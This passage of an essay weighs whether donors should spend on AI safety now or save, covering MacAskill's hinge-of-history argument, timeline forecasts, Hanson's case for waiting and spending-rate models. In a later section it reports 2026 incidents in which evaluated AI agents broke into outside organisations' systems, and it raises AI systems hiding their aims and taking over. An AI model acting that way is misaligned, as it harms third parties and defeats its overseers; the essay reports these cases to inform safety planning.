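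The comparison with 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks we are still better placed. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and serious work on population ethics (the value of creating new people) began only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still don't know how easily civilisation would recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If later generations settle these questions, they may find that some of our best-intended work did harm. MacAskill thinks donors should stop waiting at some point, since learning will slow and each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

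The moral part of this argument depends on what we think moral progress is. If we believe there are moral truths to discover, we have a reason to trust later generations that we may lack if we only want to promote our own values. For example, a Victorian might have preferred a clumsy attempt to spread Victorian values to a competent attempt by his descendants to spread their own.

Mogensen doubts that the evidence shows a trend of rising influence. MacAskill compares several past dates with the present, but he says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. His comparisons mainly support a single increase, from earlier generations to ours. That would make us the most influential generation so far, which is also an exceptional position. More than 100 billion people have already lived, so by the self-sampling assumption the prior chance of being among the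 million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill can't easily use that assumption to reject the claim that we live at the most influential time ever while accepting that we are the most influential generation so far. A rise in the value of direct work also doesn't settle whether to save, if the value of investment has risen too.

Shulman raised a more practical objection in his comment on the post. More knowledge doesn't mean that an extra dollar achieves more, because other people have that knowledge too and will already have funded the best projects. The campaign that eradicated smallpox did far more good for its cost than global health projects can now do in a more crowded field. Starting a field such as AI safety does more per person than enlarging it by 1% later. Shulman also thought that past generations knew more than MacAskill gave them credit for. Alan Turing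 and other computing pioneers discussed the dangers of intelligent machines, and people in the early twentieth century worried about engineered plagues.

The inductive argument is a good reason to value research and to be humble about our plans, and David can fairly use it to support his study of which measures would help. It is a weaker reason to hold back money for everything else. Knowledge tends to accumulate, but the opportunity to use it can disappear, as with the gentle push in the asteroid example. If a lock-in happens before the better-informed people are born, their knowledge will come too late to affect it.

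### How MacAskill's view has changed

By 2022 MacAskill described the present with more urgency. In Shelf Awareness' *William MacAskill* (2022), published as his book *What We Owe the Future* came out, he said that because of AI and biotechnology "we may be approaching a critical juncture in human history".

In an interview released by 80,000 Hours in March 2025, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill about his earlier scepticism. MacAskill described it as an "outside view", in which one starts from how unlikely it is that we live at a crucial time and expects broad trends to continue. Someone taking an "inside view" tries to understand the causes at work. In early 2020, someone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that the world was about to change, although ordinary trends suggested otherwise. MacAskill had been informally checking which approach made better predictions.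 He thought that certain people around him who used the inside view had been right about the pandemic, vaccines, solar power and AI, and that this approach "just has consistently had the right answer".

He gave two further reasons. One was that the evidence about AI had improved. "We are just in this radically different position epistemically compared to 2017", he said. AI systems were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, and he thought the automation of AI research was in sight. The other was that investment in AI was growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he said "the next five or 10 years really are a special time". He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, don't share many of his views.

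Recent progress in AI can't supply a Bayes factor of ten million. An ordinary century would need to have at most a one in ten million chance of seeing such progress, and AI could easily advance this fast in a century that locked nothing in. But the progress can matter to someone who starts from MacAskill's 2019 estimate. Suppose they had thought such progress 50% likely if this century was the hinge and 5% likely if it wasn't. The Bayes factor is then 10, which raises a probability of 1% to about 9%, and one of 0.1% to about 1%. These likelihoods are only illustrative, but they suggest that the evidence could justify taking seriously the claim that this century is the hinge, without making it probable.

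MacAskill has therefore mostly changed how much he trusts very low priors. The record he cites gives this change some support, though he wishes he had tested it more formally. A handful of remembered successes, several of them about exponential trends over a few years, is also limited evidence about what will last for millions of years.

The scale-up of investment is more useful than the general argument from growth for judging timing, because it singles out this decade. It shows that AI will probably advance unusually far in these years. Whether a donor's money does unusually much good in them depends on how fast spending on safety and governance also grows, and on what people can usefully do before the technology arrives.

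In the same interview, MacAskill described an experience that fits badly with his inductive argument. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found them frustrating, because he thought the work was too speculative to have much effect. He now considers it enormously influential. The people in those seminars knew far less about AI than researchers do today, but hardly anyone else was working on the problem. He hopes early work on other challenges of advanced AI, which he and Moorhouse listed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), can have a similar effect. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists papers from 2026 on international AI projects, a convention to govern rapid AI progress, and the character of AI systems.

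## How soon the transition may come and which work cannot wait

MacAskill came to think the next five or ten years are special largely because AI is advancing so fast. Three of the five conditions for a pivotal present depend on timing: the transition must be near, people must be able to do useful work on it now, and they must be unable to do that work as well later. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, there is time only for work that produces results almost immediately, whereas arrival in 2060 would leave time for nearly any work and for waiting before starting it.

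### The newest forecasts

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, moved his median date (the date by which he thinks this is as likely as not to have happened) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again later that year.

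The method that the AI Futures Project now trusts most starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI already makes them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to engineers working 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If engineers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the gain starts at 0.2 and takes 33 months to reach 19, so even a large error about the present speed moves the date by only about a year. The doubling time matters more, because if it is ten months instead of five, the wait is 42 months instead of 21.

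These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can and that no government slows them down. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, also thinks their model is overconfident. He lowers its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much wider group, a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median panellist gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's dates in the table assume that this happens. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has questions on two levels of general AI.

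| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system does well on several set tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
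| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Differences in definition explain part of the gap, because a system that replaces programmers might still be a poor judge or manager. But Kokotajlo's 2030 and the experts' 2050 are for fairly similar abilities, so a real disagreement remains. The experts' answers imply a lower chance of an early date than the table suggests. If there is an 80% chance of such AI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of having it by 2050 is about 40%.

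In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 co-authors, some of them senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They don't predict a date, but report that some experts expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a few years. Their evidence includes Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so we should treat them with some caution.

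Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, r. On the usual model, which holds computing power fixed, the effective AI workforce is proportional to the total research done so far raised to the power r. Each doubling of that total takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and progress slows. If r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and if r is 1.9, each takes a little over half as long.

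Historical data from three areas of AI research put r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report on the paper for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If research were fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Hinton and his co-authors acknowledge that shortages of hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this. We can learn more from their argument about how fast progress would be once research was automated than about when research will be automated. But if the transition could be that short, people would have to do much of their preparation before it began.

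### Why the forecasts should be broad

Toby Ord argued in 2026 that we should spread our probability over a wide range of dates instead of asking whether AI timelines are short or long. He forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because many plans have to produce results before AI reaches it. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

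One reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone who gives a narrow range has to be nearly certain that most of them are wrong. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The median estimate of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

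Forecasts also change quickly. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that in early March, her January prediction of the length of software tasks AI could handle by the end of the year already looked too cautious. Kokotajlo moved his dates later after publishing *AI 2027*, then earlier again.

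Forecasters are also far less certain than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but his 80% interval for AI that matches top experts runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo thinks there is only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

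Adding the first three terms gives a 76% chance by January 2037, which is roughly the period "the present" covers here. Ord puts the chance for the same period at a little under 50%. So the nearness condition is about as likely as not to hold on Ord's view, and it probably holds on Kokotajlo's. Many on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would presumably give a lower chance.

We could narrow the range if we had good reason to trust some forecasters more than others. One reader of Ord's argument, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, didn't think deferring to other experts would lengthen his timeline by much. (He also thought that work does more good if AI comes early, but that doesn't affect when it will come.) Relying on one's own forecast may be reasonable for someone who has studied the evidence closely, but most donors and legislators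 can't judge whose model is best, so a broad forecast suits them better.

### Neither waiting nor betting on one date

Officials shouldn't choose whichever date suits them just because experts disagree. Ord compares their position to that of a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the danger because the experts also think it credible that nothing will happen. Officials also can't wait for the experts to agree, since the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, and by then only the crudest responses will be left.

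But a 20% chance of an eruption isn't a reason to plan as if one were certain. Suppose there is a 40% chance that transformative AI comes early and a 60% chance that it comes late, and that each case needs its own preparations. If the good we do in each case rises with the square root of what we spend on it, putting the whole budget into the likelier case gives an expected value of 0.6 × √1, or 0.6. Putting 31% into the early case and 69% into the late one gives

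0.4 × √0.31 + 0.6 × √0.69 ≈ 0.72

This applies to everyone's combined spending, but a single foundation might do best to put all its money into whichever case others have neglected. Ord thinks that governments and academics have done too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may be close to betting on one.

Preparing for a late arrival also means preparing for a different world. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections. Different companies may be ahead, and China may have built its own chip industry. Public opinion may have hardened if many people have lost their jobs to AI. A plan that depends on who runs a particular company today would be of little use by then. People who had loudly predicted transformative AI by 2028 might have lost their credibility.

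Work that takes years can still be worthwhile. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book on existential risk, because planning, writing and publishing a book and having it influence anyone takes about five years. He now gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if he were sure of having enough time. That loss changes his decision only if his next-best option is at least 80% as good, and he points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when a project taking five to ten years looks like the best option, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

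The 80% figure depends heavily on the forecast. If the median forecast were 2030, a book that starts to have influence in 2031 would keep less than half its value. The calculation also accounts only for the chance of being too late. Ord notes that safety and governance may be more neglected now than they will be in a few years, which is another, sometimes stronger, reason to choose direct work today.

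### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to be a large part of the world when it arrives, and still thinks that most work on its risks should wait. In other words, he accepts that AI is important but denies that the present is pivotal. He made the case in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and again in a 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

He starts from the two familiar reasons to delay spending: we will know more later, and invested money earns returns. So anyone who wants to spend now needs a specific reason to think early work has unusual leverage.

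Hanson also thinks that people who work on a problem too early usually waste their effort. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, perhaps by founding a field to study them. They couldn't have done anything useful because they knew nothing about the systems involved. Engineers do anticipate accidents that never happen, such as two pipes bursting at once in a nuclear plant, but they work from the plans of a particular plant.

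Finally, like Garfinkel, he expects AI's problems to appear on a small scale, in time for people to fix them. He compares them to car crashes, which are small, local and frequent, so people could wait for real ones before deciding how to prevent them.

Hanson accepts one exception: if a single breakthrough could suddenly produce an AI system more powerful than everything else on Earth, people could influence that system only before the breakthrough. If the breakthrough were on average 200 years away but equally likely in any year, there would be a 0.5% chance of it next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. He thinks such a breakthrough is very unlikely because innovation usually consists of many small steps. The speed of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. If progress is gradual and we are only halfway after 70 years, we are very unlikely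 to cover the other half in the next five years.

Even during the wait, he says, somebody should always be asking whether the time has come, and he thinks a dozen people might be enough, or perhaps a hundred. He also suggests setting up a system to track progress. He worries that a larger campaign could use up the public's trust. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that the time has come to colonise space, and people may not believe them when it finally has.

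Much of this depends on how far away the transition is. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century off, and he objected to building a field long before anyone needed it. He thought the right time to start is when building the field would take about as long as the time left before we need it. About ten years before Ord wrote, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes ten years to build and transformative AI is twelve years away, then by Hanson's rule we should build it now. To keep his conclusion, he would have to reject nearly all current forecasts.

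Hanson's evidence that innovation is gradual also doesn't guarantee a long warning. Automated research with an r of 1.5 would improve AI in small steps, but each doubling would take only 71% as long as the last. People might see every step and still not have time to respond.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

Hanson's last premise, that problems will become apparent in time, is now easier to test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

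These incidents support Hanson in some ways. AI systems failed on a small scale before failing on a large one. People found out, published what they learned, and changed what they were doing. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training for two weeks. Researchers now have real failures to study, as Hanson said they should.

But the incidents also weaken another part of his argument. In the 2022 essay he wrote that no recent system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. If an AI system that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending cars to waiting customers, for example, the firm would notice and replace it. He saw little reason to worry about other people losing control of their own systems, provided they had enough liability insurance. Hugging Face and the three organisations were harmed because somebody else lost control. Insurance might cover a break-in of that size, but no insurer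 could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Suppose small failures appear when AI is one year's progress away from causing a disaster. At today's pace, developers have a year to find and fix the cause. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they have about five weeks. The incidents are a reason to expect warnings, but we can't infer from them how much time there will be between a warning and a disaster.

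Some dangers may also not appear first in a smaller form. A general who uses AI to seize a government has to succeed only once, and an AI system that hides its aims may behave well until it no longer needs to. For failures that do appear early, the incidents mean that even Hanson should want more people working on them sooner. He said in 2019 that it was a fine time to deal with concrete problems already in front of us, and there are now more such problems.

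### Which work suits an early date

The best time to act depends on the kind of work. In 2014 Ord compared the value of an hour of early work on existential risk with that of an hour of later work. He called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done closer to the danger.

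Four other effects favour starting early.

- Course setting means finding out which direction to take. A correction does more good the sooner people make it, because they spend less time going the wrong way.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills or making an organisation work better. If people do it early, they have more years in which to use the improvement.
- Growth means turning present effort into more effort later, for example by investing money or recruiting people.
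- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth storey before its ninth, however many of them there are.

The value of recruiting also depends on how much time is left. If an hour spent recruiting adds to a movement that grows by 20% a year, that hour becomes 114 hours after 26 years, about 9 after 12 years, and only 1.7 after 3 years. Ord thought in 2014 that an hour of early movement building might well produce a hundred extra hours later. That was plausible for someone who expected the transition in 2040, 26 years later, but an hour of recruiting today has much less time to grow.

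In 2014, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific dangers to the decades after that. His own median is now 2038, so although the milestones differ, the expected date has barely moved in twelve years. By his 2014 schedule, it is now time to shift towards research on specific dangers.

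Ord recognised that the line between early and late work is not sharp. A movement needs research to form around, and people may join because they find that research interesting. Researchers also learn things from real experiments that planning alone would not teach them. Some early work, though, only solves easy problems that others would soon have solved. Solving them sooner helps little unless AI may arrive before others get to them.

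### What people can leave to later AI

In 2014, Ord mainly compared the work people do at different times. If AI systems become able to do research, they will do much of the later work, which strengthens the case for waiting. A thousand people working for five years put in 5,000 researcher-years. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to AI development, and one million would match those 5,000 years in less than two days. Work with many steps that must be done in order wouldn't speed up nearly as much, but for many problems the speedup would still be enormous.

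MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the strongest conclusion one could draw from this, that people today should work only on alignment. The argument is that a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over, making preparations for other problems pointless, while an aligned one would solve those problems better than we could.

They agree that this is right for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand helps mainly in the years before then. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences to come late in the process. A few people should understand these subjects because they may affect other problems, but a large effort now would have limited value.

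The argument fails if a problem arrives before AI that can solve it. AI might disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage. It might also help people seize power before it is capable enough to do so by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because seizing power is easier when AI systems have help from humans who already hold some. If these people succeed, no one else will be able to use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because they will control it.

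For other problems, the chance to prepare ends well before the problem arrives. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build in later decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Even with good advice, governments take years to negotiate treaties and train officials. Voters also usually have to wait years to replace a leader, and whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.

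They call another such opportunity the "veil of ignorance", borrowing John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. The United States and China don't know which of them will develop superintelligence first. Suppose each has an even chance of controlling everything, and values a share of control at its square root. Without an agreement, each expects 0.5 × √1, or 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%, each expects

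0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

So both sides gain by agreeing beforehand. Once one side has won, it no longer has any reason to agree, because full control is worth 1 to it and 80% is worth only 0.89. For the same reason, it would want to break an agreement it had already made. An early agreement is therefore valuable only if something can hold the winner to it, and it is hard to see what could if the winner is far stronger than everyone else. The argument is more convincing within a country, where people can divide control of AI among several institutions before anyone becomes strong enough to object.

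People can also change how soon AI can help and whom it helps. Researchers can collect data and write clear questions for future systems to work on. When progress is very fast, getting useful help even a few months sooner could matter a great deal. Governments can remove rules that would stop officials from using a secure AI adviser in a crisis. Companies can decide whether their systems flatter politicians or challenge them. Because this work complements later AI labour, it becomes more valuable the more we expect AI to do.

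### Five tasks

To decide whether a task can wait, we can ask whether people will have capable, trustworthy AI before they need the result and before any useful option disappears. The table applies this test to five tasks, mostly drawn from MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples.

| Task | What decides the timing | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | AI should soon be much faster, and the option stays open | Leave most of it |
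| Learning to check whether AI researchers are trustworthy | People need to know before they rely on their work | Now |
| Preventing a small group from using AI to seize a government | Those who stand to gain will resist once they know who they are | Now |
| Preparing officials to use AI advice | Training and changes to purchasing rules take years | Start now |
| Deciding how to share out space | Later advice will be better, but the first settlers may fix the result | Agree on a delay now and leave the rest |

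Leaving the drug search means that patients who would have benefited in the meantime lose a treatment, and someone who cares mainly about people now alive may not accept that. The argument for waiting is also weaker if the AI expected to take over the search arrives 20 years late.

Checking whether AI systems can be trusted to do research is the hardest task to postpone, because every plan to leave work to AI depends on it. A system with hidden aims could produce a million researcher-years of misleading advice. People can use AI to help develop the checks, but they need an independent way to tell whether that help is honest.

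Only some of the work on space needs to be done now. The decision about who should own distant star systems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, either for the time being or without wide approval. That would let people with better advice make the decision later, and would prevent whoever gets there first from making it for them.

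Some of these answers depend on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, a three-year training programme for officials will finish too late, and a law will help only if parliament passes it very soon. If it arrives in 2050, many of the officials trained today will have retired, and their successors could start training in the 2040s with better material. The urgency of checks on AI systems that do research depends less on the date, because companies are already handing part of their research to AI.

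## What each claim implies for choosing causes and timing spending

Whether a foundation should pay to train officials or buy malaria nets depends on how much good each use of the money would do. Knowing that the training takes years isn't enough to decide. The importance claim and the pivotal-present claim affect different parts of the comparison.

### Where each claim enters

The importance claim raises the scale of the problem in 80,000 Hours' formula. If AI turns out to matter ten times as much as we thought, and nothing else changes, a dollar spent on AI does ten times as much good as we thought, whether it is spent in 2026 or 2040. This strengthens the case for spending on AI rather than malaria, without changing which year is better for spending on AI.

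The pivotal-present claim, if true, raises the value of spending now relative to spending later. Someone who can save has at least three options: spend on AI now, invest and spend on AI later, or spend on another cause. Suppose $1,000 does 1 unit of good if spent on nets, 3 if spent on AI today, and 6 if invested and spent on AI in 2040. AI is then the best cause, but the best use of the money this year is to save it. If spending the $1,000 on AI today did only half a unit of good, it would be worse than buying nets, but AI would still be the best cause for anyone willing to wait.

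| Is AI very important? | Is the present pivotal? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Treat AI as the top problem and spend on direct work now, even if that empties the fund |
| Yes | No | Treat AI as the top problem, but save, train people and study which measures would help |
| No | Yes | Take any cheap chance that will soon disappear, if it beats other causes, and otherwise work on something else |
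| No | No | Work on other problems, and check now and then whether either answer has changed |

Small matters can have deadlines too, as in the third row. If companies are about to settle on a format for labelling AI-generated pictures, and will keep it for decades, it might be worth an engineer spending a week on it this year, even if AI never becomes important for much beyond making pictures.

David holds the position in the second row, which doesn't require him to leave all the money in an investment account. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) lists several kinds of work that produce results only after some years, such as founding a research field, building a movement, finishing a doctorate and training students. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks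 they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also warns that most projects of this kind achieve less than quicker ones if we count only the next three years.

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* considers a purer version of the second row, in which donors hold their money until AI can replace human staff. Organisations struggle to grow today because they can't hire enough good people. If they could pay for AI workers instead, a large fund might achieve a lot quickly. A donor persuaded by this case would believe that AI matters more than anything else and still spend almost nothing on it this year. The episode also covers reasons against saving. New money might crowd out the saver's, the best opportunities might be gone in a richer world, and the people in charge of the fund might change their values while they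 wait.

### Spending now or later

Suppose a donor knows that the transition will come in ten years. She can spend $1 million on AI work today, or invest it and spend the proceeds just before the transition. At 5% a year after inflation, she would have $1.63 million. Let k be the good a dollar does then, as a fraction of the good it does today. Waiting is better if

1.63 × k > 1, or k > 0.61

So waiting is better only if the later opportunities are at least 61% as good as today's. Over 200 years, when money grows about 17,000-fold, waiting would be better even if a dollar then did a ten-thousandth as much good as it does now.

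A crash or fraud might also wipe out the fund, or its managers might divert it to another purpose. If there is a 3% chance each year of losing the fund in one of these ways, the expected growth factor for one year is 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02.

| Real return | Yearly risk of losing the money or its purpose | Expected growth over ten years | How good later opportunities must be, compared with today's |
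|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1.63-fold | 61% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.20-fold | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.98-fold | 103% |
| 20% | None | 6.2-fold | 16% |
| 20% | 5% | 3.7-fold | 27% |

With a 5% annual return and a 5% annual risk, the saver's expected wealth falls slightly each year. Over two centuries, the expected result is a loss of about 40% instead of a 17,000-fold gain. A 20% return makes waiting attractive even if opportunities get much worse, but few investors earn that for long.

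These figures also hold only if the donor knows the date of the transition. If there is an even chance that it comes within the ten years, and money unspent by then is wasted, later opportunities have to be 1.23 times as good as today's for waiting to be the better choice at a 5% return. If the chance is 76%, as Kokotajlo forecasts, they have to be about 2.6 times as good. A donor who watches AI closely could spend the money early if the transition seemed near, but a grant made in a hurry probably achieves less.

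For David, who wants to wait until 2040, the forecast of what other people will fund matters far more than his investment returns. Fourteen years of growth at 5% would turn his $50 million into $99 million. In the invented example from the beginning, if new funding rushed in, a dollar in 2040 would do a tenth as much good as a dollar today, so the endowment would achieve about a fifth as much as spending now. If other funders stayed away, a dollar would do five times as much good, and the endowment would achieve about ten times as much as spending now.

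Another objection to long-term funds is that recipients can invest the money too (Bouchard 2025, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*). If poor people receive $10 billion today and invest it at 7%, it grows as fast as it would in a foundation earning the same return. Similarly, a foundation could give an AI safety institute a large reserve and let the institute's staff decide when to spend it. Growth alone is therefore no reason for David to keep the money himself. He needs to think that he or his successors would spend it better than the institute.

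### How fast to spend

A donor doesn't have to choose a single date. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the standard result for someone who spreads a fixed budget over time. He states it for a household, but it also applies to a charity that is the only funder of its cause. The best plan is to spend the same share of the remaining fund each year:

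share spent each year = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the real return on investment, δ is the rate at which the funder discounts good done later, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. If γ is 1, doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of good, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The formula then reduces to δ, so the return on investment doesn't affect the share.

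A funder who cares equally about all times still has to discount for the chance that money will come too late. Suppose the transition has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year, or about a 50% chance within a decade, and that money is useless afterwards. With γ at 1, the funder should spend 7% of the fund each year, which is $3.5 million in the first year for a $50 million fund. With a 5% return, the share falls to 6% if γ is 2 and rises to 9% if γ is 0.5. To justify spending a third of the fund in the first year with γ at 1, the chance of the transition would have to be about one in three per year.

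But this foundation isn't the only funder of AI work, and Trammell's main result is about two funders who care about the same problem but differ in patience. In the simplest versions of his model, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later, because money from one makes the other's next dollar in the same period less useful. When the patient funder is small, a law forcing it to spend some of its fund each year is almost as bad for it as losing the whole fund. Donors do differ in patience. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of 377 respondents didn't discount future good merely for being in the future, while 10% discounted it by at least 5% a year.

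David could use this to argue that the foundation should save while others spend. But the model assumes that each funder starts with a fixed budget, so impatient funders have less left later. In AI, new funders keep arriving. If governments and companies spend far more on safety in 2035 than today, the present is the neglected period, and the argument about crowding supports Maria's position.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk. The funder can save, pay for safety research, or buy influence over how companies develop AI. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, further preparation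 helps a lot, and beyond some point more makes little difference.

They concluded that the community should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year, depending on the scenario. It was spending at most 3%. If AGI had a median date of 2030, the best rate over the rest of that decade was about 25% if success was easy and 35% if it was hard. If the median was 2040, the best rate was about 18% if success was easy and 8% if it was hard. Difficulty raises the best rate in the first case and lowers it in the second because of the S-shaped curve. When AGI is near and the problem is hard, only a large effort now can reach the steep part of the curve. When there is more time, the funder can save up for a larger effort later.

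The rising price of influence could also justify spending quickly when AGI was far away. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought only 60% as much influence over AI development as it had in 2015, and that this would eventually fall to 2% as more people competed for influence. If research couldn't replace influence, and its price was rising quickly, spending fast could be optimal in the model even with a median AGI date of 2050. The present would then be pivotal because the chance to buy influence cheaply was disappearing, even though AGI was decades away.

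The best schedule had a fairly modest advantage over spending 4% a year. With medium difficulty, it did 39% better if the median date was 2030 and 15% better if it was 2040. In the hard case with a median of 2050, it did less than 2% better. By comparison, having 50% more money raised the chance of success by 22% under the standard assumptions.

We should treat the model's percentages as a historical record rather than current advice. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He based one input, a starting return of 20% that falls towards 8.5%, on the growth of effective altruists' wealth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Of that total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. Without his fortune,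 the growth since 2015 is about 6% a year. The model included a 2% yearly discount for other disasters and for research becoming useless, but this didn't cover the risk of a donor going bankrupt.

The results also depend on how the modeller describes the problem. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI comes soon. In both models, the best rate is higher when AGI is closer, but the rates differ severalfold. Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it handled other people's research poorly, which matters because the funder's schedule has little effect if outsiders do most of the work.

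### Preparing for 2027, 2035 or 2045

Besides when to spend, there is the question of which arrival date to prepare for, since the same effort may do more good if AI comes early than if it comes late. Many people in AI safety believe that effort has more leverage if AI arrives early, because few people would be working on the problem and the danger would be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, disputes this. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

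- If it happens by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely build it, and progress will probably be very fast afterwards. Governments will have adopted little AI, and there will be no binding international agreements. The AI safety community will be rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money usefully in time.
- If it happens by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China might. The current companies may have lost their position. Governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation will probably be slower.
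- If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers will know much more, and people may have time to use human-level AI on the remaining problems before anything much stronger exists.

The first of these dates is now less than 15 months away.

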